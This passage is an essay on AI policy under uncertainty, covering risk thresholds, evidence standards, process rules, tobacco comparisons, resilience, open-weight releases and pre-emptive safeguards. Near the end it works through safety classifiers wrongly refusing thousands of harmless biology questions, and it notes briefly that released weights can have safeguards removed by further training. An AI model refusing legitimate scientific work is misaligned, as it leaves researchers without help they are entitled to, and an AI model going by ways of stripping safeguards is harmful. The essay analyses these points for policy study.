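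The same reasoning applies to the forecasters whose median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the biology trial. If such an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, a precaution that prevented one in ten such outbreaks would save an expected 30 lives that year at a 0.3% risk and 20 at a 0.2% risk. A government willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death should pay up to $300 million for the precaution before the trial and up to $200 million after it. The trial should change the government's decision only if the precaution costs between $200 million and $300 million.

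### When nobody knows the probability

Regulators can also wait and collect more evidence. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) works out when they should. They should block a technology at once if mistakenly blocking it would do far less harm than mistakenly allowing it, and allow it if mistakenly blocking it would do far more. Between these extremes, they should wait and monitor. This middle range is wider when science is better at telling harmful technologies from harmless ones. If the available studies cannot tell them apart at all, the range disappears, and regulators have to decide solely by comparing the expected harm from each mistake.

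Some well-known principles take only one of the errors into account. The strictest version of the precautionary principle that Kaivanto discusses would block a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Even a precise null result could not meet that standard. At the other extreme, a US think tank has argued that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Anyone who applied that argument literally would reject the precaution that costs 1 in the example above, however large the possible loss.

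In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole calculation. AI disasters have no record of similar events, such as insurers use to estimate the risk of a car crash, and no precise model, such as poker players use to calculate the odds of a hand. Estimates of their probability are therefore personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are also uncertain, and a restriction meant to reduce a risk could increase it.

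The biology forecasts support this objection. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, so a threshold of 0.2% would split the panel. The rule is still useful for precautions that are very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss they avert. Most of the panel would accept a precaution with a threshold of 0.001% and reject one with a threshold of 10%. A government that declines to estimate the probability and does nothing has in effect treated it as too low to justify action.

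Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of doing so. This is a good argument against requiring a license to build an AI model, but a much weaker one against funding better defenses.

### Waiting for evidence or producing it

Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They recommend no particular policy, but others have proposed rules that would ease the dilemma by producing evidence.

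*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of California's governor, recommends that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outside researchers have legal protection when they test models, and that there be a system for reporting harms after release. It also rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. For example, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would be devastating. If simulations, laboratory tests and historical comparisons also count, a flat total is only one piece of evidence among several.

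Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that high demands for evidence can stop people from collecting it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 such rules, including requirements for registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only the EU had enacted incident reporting as of February 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several governments have since begun to introduce rules of this kind.

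Bommasani and others argued in an earlier article that evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones too vague, and they fear that others will use such arguments as an excuse for delay. The two sides now want many of the same things, including disclosure, outside assessment and incident reports. They differ mainly over how much proof to require before governments impose stricter limits.

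The official can also calculate the value of producing evidence. Having put the probability of harm at 15%, the official will not pay 100 for a precaution that would avert a loss of 500. Suppose, however, that a reporting rule costs 5 and would show whether the harm is real before it does any damage. There is a 15% chance that the reports confirm the harm, in which case the official can spend 100 to avert 500, a gain of 400. The expected gain is therefore 60, or 55 after paying for the reports. If the reports arrive when only half of the 500 can still be averted, the rule is worth 17.5. If they arrive after all the damage is done, the rule loses 5. Process rules are therefore a good response to uncertainty about slow harms, but they don't protect against a disaster that arrives without warning.

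The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization, is more skeptical of new rules. ICLE's *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* calls short-run data "a poor basis for confident policy conclusions in either direction", because electrification and computing were slow to show up in aggregate data. It recommends "strategic forbearance", which means enforcing existing laws, updating outdated ones and holding off on prescriptive new ones. In comments to the White House's science office, ICLE adds that waiting has an option value, because regulators can write better rules later and avoid imposing early costs that nobody can recover.

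ICLE takes commercial spaceflight as its model. Under a 2004 law, US regulators could not impose safety rules on the design of passenger spacecraft until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. But operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing, and the government still licensed launches and investigated accidents. ICLE credits this approach with helping a new industry grow while regulators collected flight data.

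Spaceflight is a good precedent for products whose failures are obvious and mostly hurt people who accepted the risk. Some possible AI harms don't fit that description. Economists could miss the loss of 400,000 jobs, and the victims of an epidemic would not have accepted the risk. The spaceflight law also required disclosure, so it resembles the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. The main disagreement is over how burdensome such rules are. Casper and colleagues think documentation is usually a light burden, while ICLE complains that a California law on documenting training data has in effect become a national standard.

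ICLE's warning about short-run data also applies to its own argument. If the data can't support confident conclusions in either direction, then the lack of visible job losses is not a strong reason to hold off on acting, and the argument for waiting has to rest on the harm of acting too soon. One bill in Congress would improve the data with fairly little burden by requiring major companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, including those they never announce. The reports would still leave out people whom companies decided not to hire.

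### Is this tobacco again?

Industries have used calls for more evidence to delay action on harms. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies funded research that cast doubt on the harm, then argued that the science was too uncertain to justify action. Bommasani and colleagues report that by 1954, an American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. They also describe how tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research but stressed the uncertainty in public. The first US regulation, a one-line warning on cigarette packs, came in 1966.

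AI companies, like tobacco companies, control much of the evidence about their products. They hold the usage records and internal test results, and they decide how much of this data outside researchers can see. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites work arguing that AI companies also gain influence by controlling data and computing power and by funding academic research. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study in which 88% of AI faculty at a handful of prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. This is a good reason to fund independent studies, though it doesn't show that the faculty's findings are wrong.

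The comparison with tobacco companies fails because the evidence was different. By the 1950s, researchers had already compared individual smokers with nonsmokers and found harm, so the companies that called for more research were resisting a positive result. The biology trial produced no such result, so someone who asks for more evidence about that risk is asking for evidence that is missing.

The comparison is fairer for scams and sexual deepfakes, where Bommasani and colleagues consider the evidence of harm well established. Job losses among young workers in exposed occupations are an intermediate case, because researchers have found the losses but disagree about what caused them.

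Climate change is a closer match for AI disasters, since scientists predicted most of the damage before anyone could observe it. ExxonMobil's researchers projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. But climate forecasts rest on well-understood physics and now have a track record, while forecasts of AI-aided epidemics have neither.

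The companies' behavior differs too. As Hiscott acknowledges, tobacco executives denied the danger of their product, whereas some AI executives publicize the danger of theirs. Hiscott's cynical explanation is that leaders who emphasize the risks may persuade governments to rely on them for guidance. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

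Even where the comparison fits, it is poor evidence that AI is harmful. A company facing regulation has reason to ask for more proof whether or not its product is dangerous, so the request should barely change our estimate of the danger. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the warnings that proved right. The mistaken warning about antimony in mattresses, for example, is much less famous than the one about cigarettes.

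### Defenses that help with or without AI

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that remain useful whichever forecast is right. They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. For biology, their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) recommends better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would obstruct attackers whether or not they used a chatbot.

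A null result about AI has little effect on the value of safeguards that also protect against threats not involving AI. Suppose two-thirds of the risk of a deliberate epidemic would exist without AI, and a null result halves the estimate of the remaining third. A safeguard inside a chatbot then loses half its value, while screening, which addresses the whole risk, loses only a sixth.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can get powerful AI. They argue that nonproliferation burdens companies and users who have harmed nobody. It also does little to delay access, because the best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

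Resilience also has weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against harms from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the US government's efforts underwhelming, and defenses can't prevent harm if nobody funds them. They accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. A delay of a few months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used the time to fix their systems, but would otherwise achieve little.

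For jobs, *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) recommends policies with clearly identified triggers, so that governments don't have to rely on one forecast. A government could, for example, promise to expand retraining if hiring in exposed occupations fell by a stated amount. The trigger has to be a change that would show up in the data. If the trigger were a half-point rise in the national unemployment rate, 400,000 people could lose their jobs without setting it off.

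### Which mistakes can be undone?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards for every user at once. It cannot do this after releasing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, because people can keep copies indefinitely and remove the safeguards with further training. Websites can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated people can still get copies elsewhere.

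This difference changes how much reassurance a company needs before release. Suppose a dangerous model would cause losses of 100 a year, and a thorough test costing 10 would reveal the danger in advance. Without the test, the company would find out after a year.

| Type of release | Loss if the model is dangerous | Probability of danger above which the test is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with safeguards tightened after a year | 100 | 10% |
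| Weights released, with copies in use for ten years | 1,000 | 1% |

If earlier null results have lowered the probability of danger to 5%, the company can reasonably host the model without the test, but it should not release the weights. The example assumes that losses build up gradually. Where one misuse could be catastrophic, such as by starting an epidemic, tightening a safeguard afterward can't undo the harm, so a hosted model needs a standard almost as strict as the one for released weights.

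Releasing weights also has benefits. It lets outside researchers study a model closely and lets people adapt it to languages or uses that large companies neglect. If equally capable weights are already public, another release adds little risk. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one seems acceptable.

Regulation can be hard to undo as well, as ICLE argues. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, which later became essential to online banking. Rolling back the restrictions took court rulings and executive action. Waiting can also make a mistake permanent. Bommasani and colleagues describe how engineers designed the early internet for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day, but the underlying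 weaknesses remained as the network grew and became commercial.

### Safeguards before the need is proven

In a post for METR, Righetti argues that AI companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. The classifiers that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company waited until a trial found a danger and then needed six months to build safeguards, either users would have access to a dangerous model for those six months or the company would have to delay its next release.

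Some companies have already acted before they had proof. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. Active Site's later null result doesn't show that those companies made a mistake, because a precaution in proportion to the risk is reasonable even if the harm never occurs.

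These safeguards also block some legitimate scientific questions. Suppose a chatbot receives a million biology questions, 100 of them from people planning an attack. A classifier that blocks 95% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A student can look elsewhere, but a researcher working on a vaccine might lose days. Blocking legitimate questions will do more harm as AI becomes more useful to scientists.

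Righetti expects early use to reduce the problem, because developers can refine a safeguard through stress tests and customer complaints. If they block 0.1% of harmless questions instead of 1%, mistaken refusals in the example fall from 10,000 to 1,000. They are more likely to manage that over a year of ordinary use than in the weeks after an alarming trial.

A company can also build a safeguard before deciding whether to apply it at full strength. It can test a strict classifier on a small share of its traffic and keep a milder one for the rest, provided the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Righetti recommends thinking in advance about which trial results should trigger full deployment, which also makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the results.
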